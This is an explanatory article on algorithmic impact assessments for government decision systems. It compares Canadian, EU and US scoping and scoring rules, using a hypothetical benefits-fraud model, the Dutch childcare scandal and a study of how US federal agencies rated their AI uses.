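# Algorithmic impact assessment for public decisions: what the reviews require and how far they can be enforced

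## What an algorithmic impact assessment is

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of how an algorithmic system is likely to affect people, normally completed before the system is used. Governments require or encourage them for software that helps officials decide who receives a benefit or visa, or who is investigated. Some of this software uses machine learning to find patterns in past cases, while some applies rules that a civil servant could work through on paper. Either way, the review records what the system is for, whom it might harm, and which mitigations the agency will use, such as testing, human checks or a route of appeal.

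The agency that wants to use a system usually also assesses it. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, examined more than 40 accountability policies from over 20 national and local governments. It reported that agencies used algorithmic impact assessments mainly as internal self-assessments, and that the public often could not read them.

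### A benefits agency and its model

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 20,000 applications a year and has enough investigators to look closely at 1,000 of them. The investigators now choose those applications based on tip-offs and experience. The agency wants a model, trained on the results of earlier investigations, to score every application for fraud risk and flag the 1,000 that score highest. An investigator would open each flagged application and decide what to do while the applicant waits for payment.

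If 300 of the flagged files turn out to be fraudulent, that may well be better than investigators manage unaided, and the agency will save money. But 700 honest applicants a year will wait for money the agency owes them, and they may come disproportionately from one group. If investigators used to look hardest at recent immigrants, the old files contain more proven fraud by immigrants, and a model trained on those files will keep flagging immigrants. Giving the investigator the final say does not fix this, because the model's flags have already determined which files are opened. Canadian policy treats such a system as partial automation of the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any score that a system presents to an officer during the process, even where the officer makes the final decision.

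Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded the money back, often in sums that ruined them. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to select risky applications for manual checks. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee reported on the affair that December, and the government resigned in January 2021. A proper review before launch would have required someone to list the model's inputs and defend the nationality indicator in writing. But officials also reclaimed families' entire benefit over small paperwork errors. A review of only the model's accuracy would have missed this practice, so an assessment also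 has to cover what happens to a family after the model flags its application.

### The steps of a review

A full review of the benefits model would go through the following steps, each of which leaves something on file.

1. Screening. The agency works out whether the assessment rules cover the model, and writes down the answer with its reasons.
2. Scoring. Staff answer set questions about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers yield a grade of risk, which can determine how much work follows.
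3. Rights analysis. Staff and lawyers name the groups that the model could harm and the rights at stake, such as equal treatment. They end with a list of harms, each with a mitigation or an admission that the agency has none.
4. Testing. Analysts run the model on past applications whose outcome they know. This gives error rates for all applicants and for particular groups.
5. Independent review and consultation. Someone who had no part in building the model reads the file, and the agency hears from claimants or their representatives. Their written comments join the assessment.
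6. Sign-off. A named official accepts the remaining risk, sends the model back for changes or drops it.
7. Publication and updating. The agency releases the assessment or a summary, and revises it when the model or its use changes.

Actual rules require some of the items on this list. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for the executive branch, requires US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. The assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential impacts, the schedule for reassessment and the costs. It must also include comments from an independent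 reviewer within the agency and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The process has no scoring step, and agencies do not have to publish the assessment. Because it covers benefits and costs alongside harms, the document is partly a business case.

Some assessments also repeat steps. Departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire, at the beginning of the design phase, when the answers can still change the plan. They complete it again before launch to confirm that the answers describe the system they built.

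### Audits, data protection assessments and ethics reviews

People often use "audit" and "impact assessment" interchangeably. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* distinguishes them mainly by when the work is done and who does it. A bias audit tests one hypothesis about a system by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Researchers and journalists typically conduct it from outside, on a system already in use. For instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three companies' face-analysis software and found that it misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. A regulatory inspection checks more broadly whether a system complies with the law, and usually needs a regulator with powers to demand access.

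For the benefits model, a journalist who obtained two years of flags and compared them across neighbourhoods would be doing a bias audit. The result might be more trustworthy than anything the agency wrote about itself, but it would come after 2,000 investigations had already taken place. It would also be narrow, since an audit that finds no difference between men and women does not rule out other kinds of discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute also counts some evaluations of systems already in use as impact assessments, but government rules mostly reserve the term for reviews done before use.

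European and UK data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data. A DPIA starts with what data the agency collects, whether it needs that data, and what the processing could do to the people concerned, while an AIA starts with the decision. The two overlap heavily because a DPIA must consider risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, not only to their privacy. A European agency with the benefits model would have to write a DPIA. Canada keeps its privacy assessment as a separate document, and OMB tells US agencies to refer to their privacy assessments in the AI assessment.

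The two reviews can conflict. Good data protection practice is to hold as little sensitive information as possible, but an analyst checking whether the model over-flags an ethnic minority needs to know who belongs to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, addresses this conflict by extending a legal basis for processing sensitive data to more organisations, including those that use high-risk AI systems built by others. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One of the Omnibus's examples is a biased risk-scoring tool for public permits or licences, which can in effect shut certain groups out of public services.

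An ethics review checks whether a proposal fits principles such as fairness or dignity, and often ends in advice. Reviewers can raise objections that even a very low error rate would not resolve, for example that the agency should not rank poor families by suspicion at all. Some algorithmic impact assessments include this kind of discussion. The Government of the Netherlands' *Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment* (2022) is a four-part tool for discussion and decision-making. Legal advisers and staff who know the field take part in all four parts, a strategic ethics consultant in two and a citizen panel in one.

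### Procedural and substantive duties

A procedural duty requires an agency to carry out a step, such as writing an assessment, regardless of the findings. A substantive duty requires it to reach or avoid a result, such as not using a system that discriminates unlawfully.

Suppose an agency tests its benefits model and finds that it wrongly flags lone parents at three times the rate of other applicants. The agency records this honestly in its assessment, an official signs it, and the agency publishes it and starts using the model. If the rules require only an assessment, the agency has fully complied. A lone parent who wants to stop the model needs some other rule, most likely discrimination law, which binds the agency with or without an assessment. By contrast, an agency that launches a fair model without assessing it breaches a procedural duty even though it harms nobody.

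How a duty can be enforced depends on whether it is procedural or substantive. A breach of a procedural duty is fairly easy to prove, because a judge can check whether an assessment is dated before the launch without understanding the model. The remedy is weak, however, because an agency ordered to write the missing assessment may be free to keep using the same model once it has done so. A substantive duty can apply to the model itself, but enforcing it requires proof of how the model affects people and a court or regulator willing to overrule the agency's judgement. Procedural duties can also help enforce substantive ones, because the error rates an agency had to record are often the evidence a claimant needs in a discrimination case, provided the claimant can obtain them.

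Most official rules mix procedural and substantive duties. Canadian departments have a procedural duty to complete and publish the questionnaire, and the resulting grade determines further requirements, including more human involvement in riskier decisions. OMB's memorandum has stricter wording, ordering agencies to stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the required practices, and to cease using AI where "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The second order is a substantive duty, though a soft one, since the agency itself judges what counts as proper.

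### Where the idea came from

Algorithmic impact assessments, like the privacy assessments that came before them, are modelled on environmental impact assessments. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before taking major actions, and the courts have treated this duty as procedural. A US statute of 2002 required federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems, and the EU made data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) compulsory for high-risk processing from 2018.

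In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed an impact assessment for algorithms used by public agencies. Agencies would assess their own systems, tell the public about them before buying them, and invite comment. They would also give outside researchers real access, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. Canada launched the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* on 4 March 2019, and new systems had to comply from 1 April 2020. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes Canada as having followed AI Now's recommendation, but the connection may have been looser, because the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* puts the start of drafting in October 2017, before AI Now's proposal.

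The self-assessment was adopted more widely than the rest of AI Now's proposal. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership found that, by 2021, most assessments in use had not substantially involved affected communities.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the US federal rules to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. That advocacy fed into the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then into a first OMB memorandum. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept the mandatory assessment.

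The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 of the AI Act of 2024 requires one from public bodies and some other deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work) for high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses that carry heavier duties.

As of December 2026, the Canadian and US duties apply, but the European one does not yet. Canada last amended its directive in June 2025, and US agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met OMB's required practices. The EU's rules for high-risk systems in fields such as public benefits were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The EU row below lists that date with the duties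 legislators adopted in 2024.

| | Who must assess | When | Who sees the result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The senior official responsible for the programme, in about 97 federal institutions | At the start of design and again before launch; later on a schedule and after changes | The public, on the Open Government Portal | Binding government policy, not a statute |
| EU | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, for most high-risk systems | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | The national market surveillance authority; for most public-sector systems, the public sees a summary | EU regulation, directly binding as law |
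| US federal government | Agencies that use high-impact AI, except the intelligence community | Before deployment, with periodic updates | A reviewer inside the agency and the official who accepts the risk; no duty to publish | OMB memorandum, binding on agencies; creates no rights for the public |

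## Deciding which systems must be assessed

These duties apply only once someone decides that the rules cover the system. That decision may take only a few lines on a form, but an agency that answers "no" does not have to write an assessment.

### Three tests

Canada's test is the widest. According to the Government of Canada's guide, a system is in scope if it "makes or supports decisions at any point in the decision-making process". The decision must be administrative, meaning it could affect someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests". Granting a permit counts, as does opening an investigation into someone's conduct. Any technology counts if it replaces or assists human judgement. The system must also be in production, meaning its output affects real clients, so a small pilot on live applications is in scope but a trial on sample data is not.

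Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does not cover national security systems, systems that only apply a clear statutory rule (such as a minimum age of 18), or systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly modified since. Some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt because of their founding statutes. This is a large gap, because the Revenue Agency also pays the Canada Child Benefit. It is the closest Canadian counterpart to the Dutch tax administration, and it could launch a fraud model without completing the federal questionnaire.

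The EU's test has two stages. Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, grouped into eight areas such as law enforcement, migration and essential services. The entry on public benefits covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, are meant to use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits", or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits. The provider of a listed system can then claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of each:

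- The system performs "a narrow procedural task", such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves "the result of a previously completed human activity", for instance by pointing out contradictions in a finished piece of work.
- It detects "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", as when an office checks completed eligibility decisions for consistency. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review".
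- It performs "a preparatory task", such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a case.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The European Commission reads the four conditions narrowly, but neither this draft nor its companion, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), is binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

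In the United States, OMB's memorandum sets two conditions for high-impact AI. The output must be "a principal basis for decisions or actions", and those decisions or actions must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, safety and access to government services. OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes are high-impact. To rebut the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of that determination, and OMB can ask for the original.

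The US exclusions are broader than Canada's in two respects. OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, and agencies can run limited pilots without the required safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB's memorandum also does not cover national security systems or most research, and the intelligence community is exempt from the safeguards.

### The benefits model under each test

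Canada's directive covers the hypothetical benefits model because investigators see its scores while deciding cases. Analysts could try the model on old files without an assessment, but the duty to assess would apply by the time the model flagged its first live application.

In an almost identical example in the EU draft, a system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud, and a human case handler then takes over. The European Commission considers this system high-risk because the flag determines which applicants face scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. The exemption would not apply either, because using personal data to predict whether someone is likely to commit fraud is profiling.

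The US answer is less certain. "Detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services" is on OMB's list, so the model is presumed to be high-impact. But the agency could argue that the flag is not a principal basis for refusing any claim, because investigators refuse claims based on what they find in the file. The better reading, which OMB's wording supports, is that opening an investigation and withholding payment are themselves "actions" with a material effect, and that the flag is the only basis for them. However, the agency itself determines whether the model is high-impact, and it can choose which decision to write about.

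### Who decides, and what a low rating saves

In all three regimes, the organisation that wants to use or sell a system makes the initial decision about whether it must be assessed. This is practical because outsiders may not know that the system exists or how staff will use it, and no central office could examine every email filter in government.

Canadian departments screen their own systems, and their lawyers advise when it is unclear whether a decision is administrative. In the EU, the provider, often a private vendor, classifies the system. An agency that bought the benefits model would start from the vendor's classification, while an agency that built the model would be the provider and would classify it itself. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement, but *EU AI Act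 amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that providers now have to supply less information.

A low rating saves a US agency a good deal of work. High-impact AI requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route of appeal and a way for the public to give feedback. A low rating also shortens the public record, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which sets out the instructions for the annual AI inventory, requires agencies to answer nine questions about risk management only for deployed high-impact uses. Officials therefore have little reason to rate a borderline system high. If they rate it too low, outsiders will struggle to notice, since the agency does not have to publish the answers that might reveal the mistake.

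Vendors can also divide one system into several harmless-looking parts and claim an exemption for each. To prevent this, the European Commission's draft treats parts as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

### Triage tools that leave the decision to a person

All three governments accept that having a human make the decision is not enough to take a system out of scope. In the EU draft, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, but the reviewer's role can help show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

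The US test leaves more room for argument. Scott Kupor, director of the federal government's personnel office, interpreted "principal basis" in an August 2026 memorandum to agencies. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) says that AI output is generally not a principal basis where an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. Even a tool that ranks job candidates can therefore avoid the high-impact category, if each score can be traced to the agency's criteria and the applicant's own answers. If officials in practice just approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact, even if the written procedure includes a review step. The memorandum covers only hiring, but it applies OMB's general definition.

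Kupor's distinction is reasonable, but an agency cannot easily apply it at the screening stage. Nobody has used the tool yet, so the agency has to predict how carefully busy staff will read files. The distinction also fits triage tools poorly, because investigators can judge every flagged file carefully without having any say in which files the model flags.

Agencies have rated triage tools inconsistently. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that agencies rated almost half of the triage tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. For the rest, a person made each final decision, but the tool had already influenced which cases got a quick answer and which got a closer look.

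### Spreadsheets and general-purpose assistants

Canada's immigration department uses Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that dates from 2018. It takes applicants' details from the department's main case system and lays them out in rows, so that an officer can work through many visa applications at once. It also supplies standard wording for refusals. The department has said that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions.

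The Government of Canada's guide to the directive includes systems that only support a decision, such as those "presenting information from multiple sources to an officer", so Chinook could be in scope even if it makes no decisions itself. An officer who sees a row of selected fields may well decide differently from one who reads the whole application. Chinook's age is a stronger reason to exempt it, because the directive applies to systems from before April 2020 only if the department has significantly modified them. The guide counts upgraded functions or a new group of clients as significant changes, but not routine maintenance. Whether Chinook needs an assessment therefore depends on how it has been changed, which outsiders cannot readily see.

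If the benefits agency replaced its model with a spreadsheet of points written by investigators, with extra points for recent arrivals, it could single out the same immigrant families. Canada's directive would still apply, but the American and European duties to assess AI would not. The spreadsheet would not count as AI in the United States, and the EU's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

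General-purpose assistants, such as chatbots that draft and summarise text, are hard to screen because the same product can do both trivial and consequential work. Whether Canada's directive applies depends on the task. It doesn't cover an officer's use of an assistant to summarise a news article, but it does cover using one to summarise a client's information to determine eligibility. The EU rules start from the provider's intended purpose, which for a general assistant may not include benefit decisions. An agency that uses the assistant for those decisions can take on the provider's duties.

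In the European Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. The Commission also exempts the translation of benefit applications, on the grounds that translation does not decide eligibility, but OMB presumes that AI translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency decision. OMB's position seems more accurate, since a mistranslated answer about income or family could cause someone to lose a benefit.

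US agencies can also report common uses of commercial AI as a group instead of listing each one. OMB's list of 20 such tasks includes summarising long reports and writing first drafts. Agencies must still report any high-impact use separately, but this depends on someone noticing that an everyday assistant has become part of a decision. In the 2025 file of commercial uses, Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. The form had no questions about what data these tools handled or who checked their output.

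### What happened to 272 federal AI uses

Das and colleagues studied how agencies described the same AI systems from one year to the next. The federal inventories contained 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, while the number of fields on the form went from 10 to 62 and then to 36. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and agencies often renamed their systems, so the researchers had to match entries across years themselves.

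They first paired entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical titles. For the remaining entries, software scored every pair by how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, and proposed the best one-to-one matches. The first author then reviewed the plausible candidates. Between 2024 and 2025, the title rules produced 1,162 matches and this review added 170, for a total of 1,332. The researchers also linked 254 uses between 2023 and 2024, and followed 150 through all three years.

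The 2023 inventory did not include impact ratings, so the comparison covers only 2024 and 2025. In 2024 agencies labelled uses "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting", both or neither. The 2025 form had a single high-impact category and a separate label for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency judged not to be.

| Rating in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | Not high-impact | No rating | Total |
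|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 102 |
| Safety-impacting | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Both | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 153 |
| **Subtotal** | **228** | **16** | **28** | **0** | **272** |
| Neither | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 | 1,045 |

Of the 272 uses that agencies had rated rights- or safety-impacting, 228 stayed in the top category and 44, about one in six, left it. The new definition probably explains few of these departures, because the old one also depended on a "principal basis" and covered the same kinds of effects. Thirteen uses moved the other way, from "neither" to high-impact.

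The form required agencies to justify their decisions on the 16 uses that they presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Classifying a use directly as "not high-impact" removed it from review more completely, but the form required no justification for the 28 uses classified this way, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of them.

Agencies often wrote the required justifications without addressing the particular system. In the 2025 inventory, they gave 109 justifications for rebutting the presumption but used only 69 distinct texts. The Justice Department wrote the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, stating that the AI "does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" for any decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on the people and bodies that OMB's memorandum identifies. The department thus repeated the definition without saying how anyone uses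 the tool. One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search service. The department described Accurint's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025, yet used this sentence to move it out of the rights-impacting category. In 2024 the department had left the question about an impact assessment for Accurint blank, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer.

Agencies also gave different ratings to similar or identical tools. PATTERN scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, and both of its 2024 entries were rated rights-impacting. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, although both are part of the Justice Department and described the same kind of score. The Department of Veterans Affairs likewise gave different ratings to two entries for Vivid ultrasound machines that it had rated the same in 2024. It reported the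 same output for both and did not explain the difference.

Entries for uses rated high-impact were often uninformative. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9%) of the deployed high-impact uses. Most of these blanks, 94, came from Veterans Affairs. The Justice Department answered the question, but for many entries it wrote only that the person responsible had relied on the department's AI governance practices. Only 26 matched uses had to report on an impact assessment in both 2024 and 2025, and for nine of them agencies gave an answer in 2024 but left the question blank in 2025.

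The study is based on public records, not on observation of what agencies do. A blank field may mean that nobody assessed the system, or only that nobody filled in the form, and a stock sentence may summarise a careful internal file. Of the 2024 entries, 801 had no accepted match in 2025, and some of those uses may have continued under new names. The study used the files as they stood in April 2026, and agencies kept revising their inventories around that month's compliance deadline. The results therefore cannot show that any agency lowered a rating to avoid review, but they do show that a member of the public usually could not tell whether a lower rating was avoidance or an honest correction.

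### A screening record that others can check

Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain every move into or out of a high-impact category. The explanation would give the old and new ratings, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Each use would keep a permanent identifier so that readers could compare entries from year to year. Kupor's memorandum includes a model form that covers some of what else is needed. An official describes the actual workflow, gives a reason for the rating and signs the form. The agency revisits the rating if the tool changes or an audit finds that human review is not working as described.

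For the benefits model, the record should first list every decision that the score affects, including decisions to investigate someone, delay a payment or issue a final refusal. It should then identify the rule that the agency relied on and explain how it applies to each decision, in terms specific to this model rather than in a sentence that would fit 32 different tools.

If the agency claims that its investigators decide independently, the record must also include evidence that someone else could test. Before launch, the agency can only provide a plan, such as giving investigators time to read whole files and letting them choose some applications themselves. After a few months, it can add figures, including how many unflagged applications the investigators opened and how many flagged ones they released without delay. If they opened only the 1,000 flagged files, the model's flags determined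 who was investigated, regardless of what the official entered on the form.

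## Scoring risk with a questionnaire

Once a Canadian department accepts that the directive covers its system, staff fill in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire. Their answers produce a score that sets the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must add. US agencies and deployers under the EU's AI Act make no comparable calculation.

### Points and levels

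The questionnaire has 65 risk questions in six areas. Points for the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The last column gives plausible scores for the hypothetical benefits model.

| Area | Main subjects | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total (rounded) | Benefits model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, clients served, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13% | 12 |
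| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 10% | 8 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, explainability, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | 9% | 8 |
| Decision | Kind of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% | 1 |
| Impact | Effects on people, how long they last, whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 | 31% | 29 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, quality, security | 16 | 55 | 33% | 32 |
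| **Total** | | **65** | **169** | **100%** | **90** |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the tool, sets the points by judging how important each question is relative to the others. Two of its officials, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, described this process to the World Privacy Forum, a research group, for Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). Kaye mentions no attempt to check the points against the harm that earlier systems caused. Departments had published only 22 assessments by then, so there was little to check them against.

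The weights are public. In the tool's code, each answer's label includes the number of points it is worth. In the example in *aia eia js*, the Government of Canada's repository for the code, a "yes" labelled "item1-3" is worth three points and a "no" labelled "item2-0" is worth none.

The raw score becomes a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and 76–100% is Level IV (very high).

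The other 41 questions cover mitigation, including consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its raw score reduced by 15%, and one that earns less gets no reduction. According to the Government of Canada, the maximum was 75 points in October 2025, so a department needed 60 to get the reduction. By May 2026 the maximum was 77 and a department needed 62.

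### A real benefits model that scored 30

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the points for every answer about a working triage model. The department runs Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. Someone may need to recalculate a benefit when new information about the claim arrives, which has created about 300,000 work items a year since 2013. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change and have officers concentrate on the rest.

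The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, so some of these questions and points may have changed.

| Question (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system use personal information as input? | Yes | 4 |
| Will it use data from several sources? | Yes | 4 |
| Will it interface with other IT systems? | Yes | 4 |
| Is the automation full or partial? | Partial | 2 |
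| What kind of decision is it? | Social assistance | 1 |
| Are the impacts reversible? | Reversible | 1 |
| How will it affect people's economic interests? | Little to no impact | 1 |
| Are the clients particularly vulnerable? | No | 0 |
| Are the stakes of the decisions very high? | No | 0 |

The model scored 30 points, which made it Level I. Of those points, 18 came from questions about data and nine from questions about impact. The model's connection to other IT systems added four times as many points as its possible effect on an unemployed person's income.

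The department gave little support for its low impact ratings. It reported that the model identifies "no change" claims correctly 90% of the time and that, at worst, it would wrongly put a claim that deserved a higher benefit in that group. That would be a real loss for someone living on the benefit. Agents spot-check a random selection of these claims, and officers recalculate a claim if the claimant inquires, but claimants who don't know they are owed money are unlikely to inquire. To justify its answers on duration, rights and equality, the department pasted in the same paragraph about reducing the backlog each time.

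Two of the answers also contradict each other. The department said that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. It then said that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned one mitigation point.

### The benefits model at 59 and 60 points

The hypothetical benefits model has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and therefore Level III. On the October 2025 figures, an agency with 59 mitigation points gets no reduction. With 60 points, the calculation becomes:

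90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

The model is now Level II. The extra point may take very little work to earn. Employment and Social Development Canada earned one for de-identifying personal information at some stage of the system's life. Its whole description of the method was "Create a primary key", which means giving each record a unique identifier. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) still lists the de-identification question under mitigation, though it gives only the current wording and not the points.

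A system can drop a level this way if its raw score falls in one of three ranges.

| Raw score | Level without the reduction | Level with the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 44–50 | II | I |
| 86–100 | III | II |
| 128–150 | IV | III |

These ranges assume rounding to the nearest whole percentage, because the official bands leave gaps, for example between 50% and 51%. A different rounding rule would move the ends of the ranges by a point.

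Because the reduction is a percentage, it takes more points off higher scores, about seven off a raw score of 44 and 19 off a score of 128. Levels II, III and IV each contain 42 possible raw scores, of which seven, 15 and 23 respectively can drop to a lower level. More than half of the scores that would place a system in the highest level can therefore fall below it, even though the tool is meant to direct the most scrutiny to the riskiest systems.

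For most other systems, mitigation makes no difference to the level. Raising the mitigation score from 20 points to 59 does not lower the level, and neither does raising it from 60 to 75. A system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III even with full marks for mitigation. The incentive to improve mitigation is therefore strongest for a team just below the 80% mark whose raw score is in one of the three ranges.

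### The duties at each level

The value of a lower level depends on the duties attached to it. Canada amended these duties in June 2025, following a draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The table uses that draft, and the final wording may differ in detail. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's standard method for studying how a policy affects people differently depending on sex, age, disability, race and similar factors.

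| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as I | Notice must also direct clients to the published explanation | Same as III |
| Explanation | General explanation of the system, published online | Also an individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | Same as II | At least two qualified experts |
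| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General, suited to each role | Same as I | Recurring, and covers technical aspects | Same as III |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; people check quality and can override it | Same as I | People review its outputs, and a person makes the final decision | Same as III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Same as I | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

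If the benefits model dropped from Level III to Level II, the agency would no longer need its deputy head's approval, recurring technical training or a human to make the final decision. Its investigators already make the decisions, so removing that last requirement would have little immediate effect. But nobody would have to check individual flags for accuracy. If the agency later wanted the model to withhold payments by itself, it would have to redo the questionnaire, because the system's function would have changed.

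Applicants lose more when a system's rating drops from Level II to Level I than when it drops from Level IV to Level III. At Level I, the department no longer needs a peer review or a Gender-based Analysis Plus, and the directive no longer gives refused applicants a right to an individual explanation. A drop from Level IV to Level III halves the minimum number of expert reviewers, and approval no longer rests with ministers.

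The draft also raised the minimum requirements by adding notice, staff training and special approval for Level I systems, which needed none of these under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive. A low score would therefore exempt a system from fewer requirements than it did when the employment insurance model received one.

Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, testing for bias, monitoring and telling clients how to challenge a decision. The mitigation score is flawed because a department can earn part of its reduction by doing what the directive already requires. Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, earned two points for having a process to test its data for bias and two more for having a route of appeal.

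Rewarding mitigation encourages teams to plan safeguards early, but at the design stage they earn points for promises because the questions begin "Will you". The department has to answer again before launch, when the same questions begin "Have you". Even real safeguards may not replace the ones that a lower level removes. For example, an audit log and good privacy controls help an applicant after something has gone wrong, but they do not put a person in charge of the final decision.

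### Adding up unlike harms

The largest area is data, with 55 points, while the single question about the kind of decision is worth at most eight. This comparison slightly understates the weight given to effects on people, because most of the impact area also covers them. Data deserves a heavy weight too, since the Dutch childcare benefit model did harm partly because of the data officials put into it. But some of the points for data measure how complicated the computing is, which has little to do with how badly the system could hurt someone.

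The decision question may also give very different decisions the same score. Staff tick every category that applies from a list of eight, such as health services, social assistance and licensing. Social assistance was worth one point in the earlier version. If every category is worth one point, staff would have to tick all eight to reach the maximum score of eight, and a model that decides whether a family receives a benefit would score the same on this question as one that processes commercial fishing licences.

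Adding up the points also dilutes the most serious answers. Suppose a system received all 52 points for impact and all eight for the decision, but none in the other four areas. Its total of 60, or 36%, would put it in Level II. No real system would have such a lopsided score, but even one with the maximum in those two areas would need another 26 points from the other four to reach Level III, or 41 with the mitigation reduction. The 2024 draft describes Level IV decisions by the severity of their effects, as likely to have "very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts", but a system's level also depends on its answers in every other area.

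A single fact can also make a system unlawful. Departments now report whether the algorithm considers protected characteristics and whether they have looked for proxies (variables that stand in for those characteristics). These are good questions, but all nine algorithm questions together are worth 15 points, so the answers could move the score by less than nine percentage points. Because no answer in the questionnaire stops a project, a department has to recognise a legal problem from the written explanation or its lawyers' advice.

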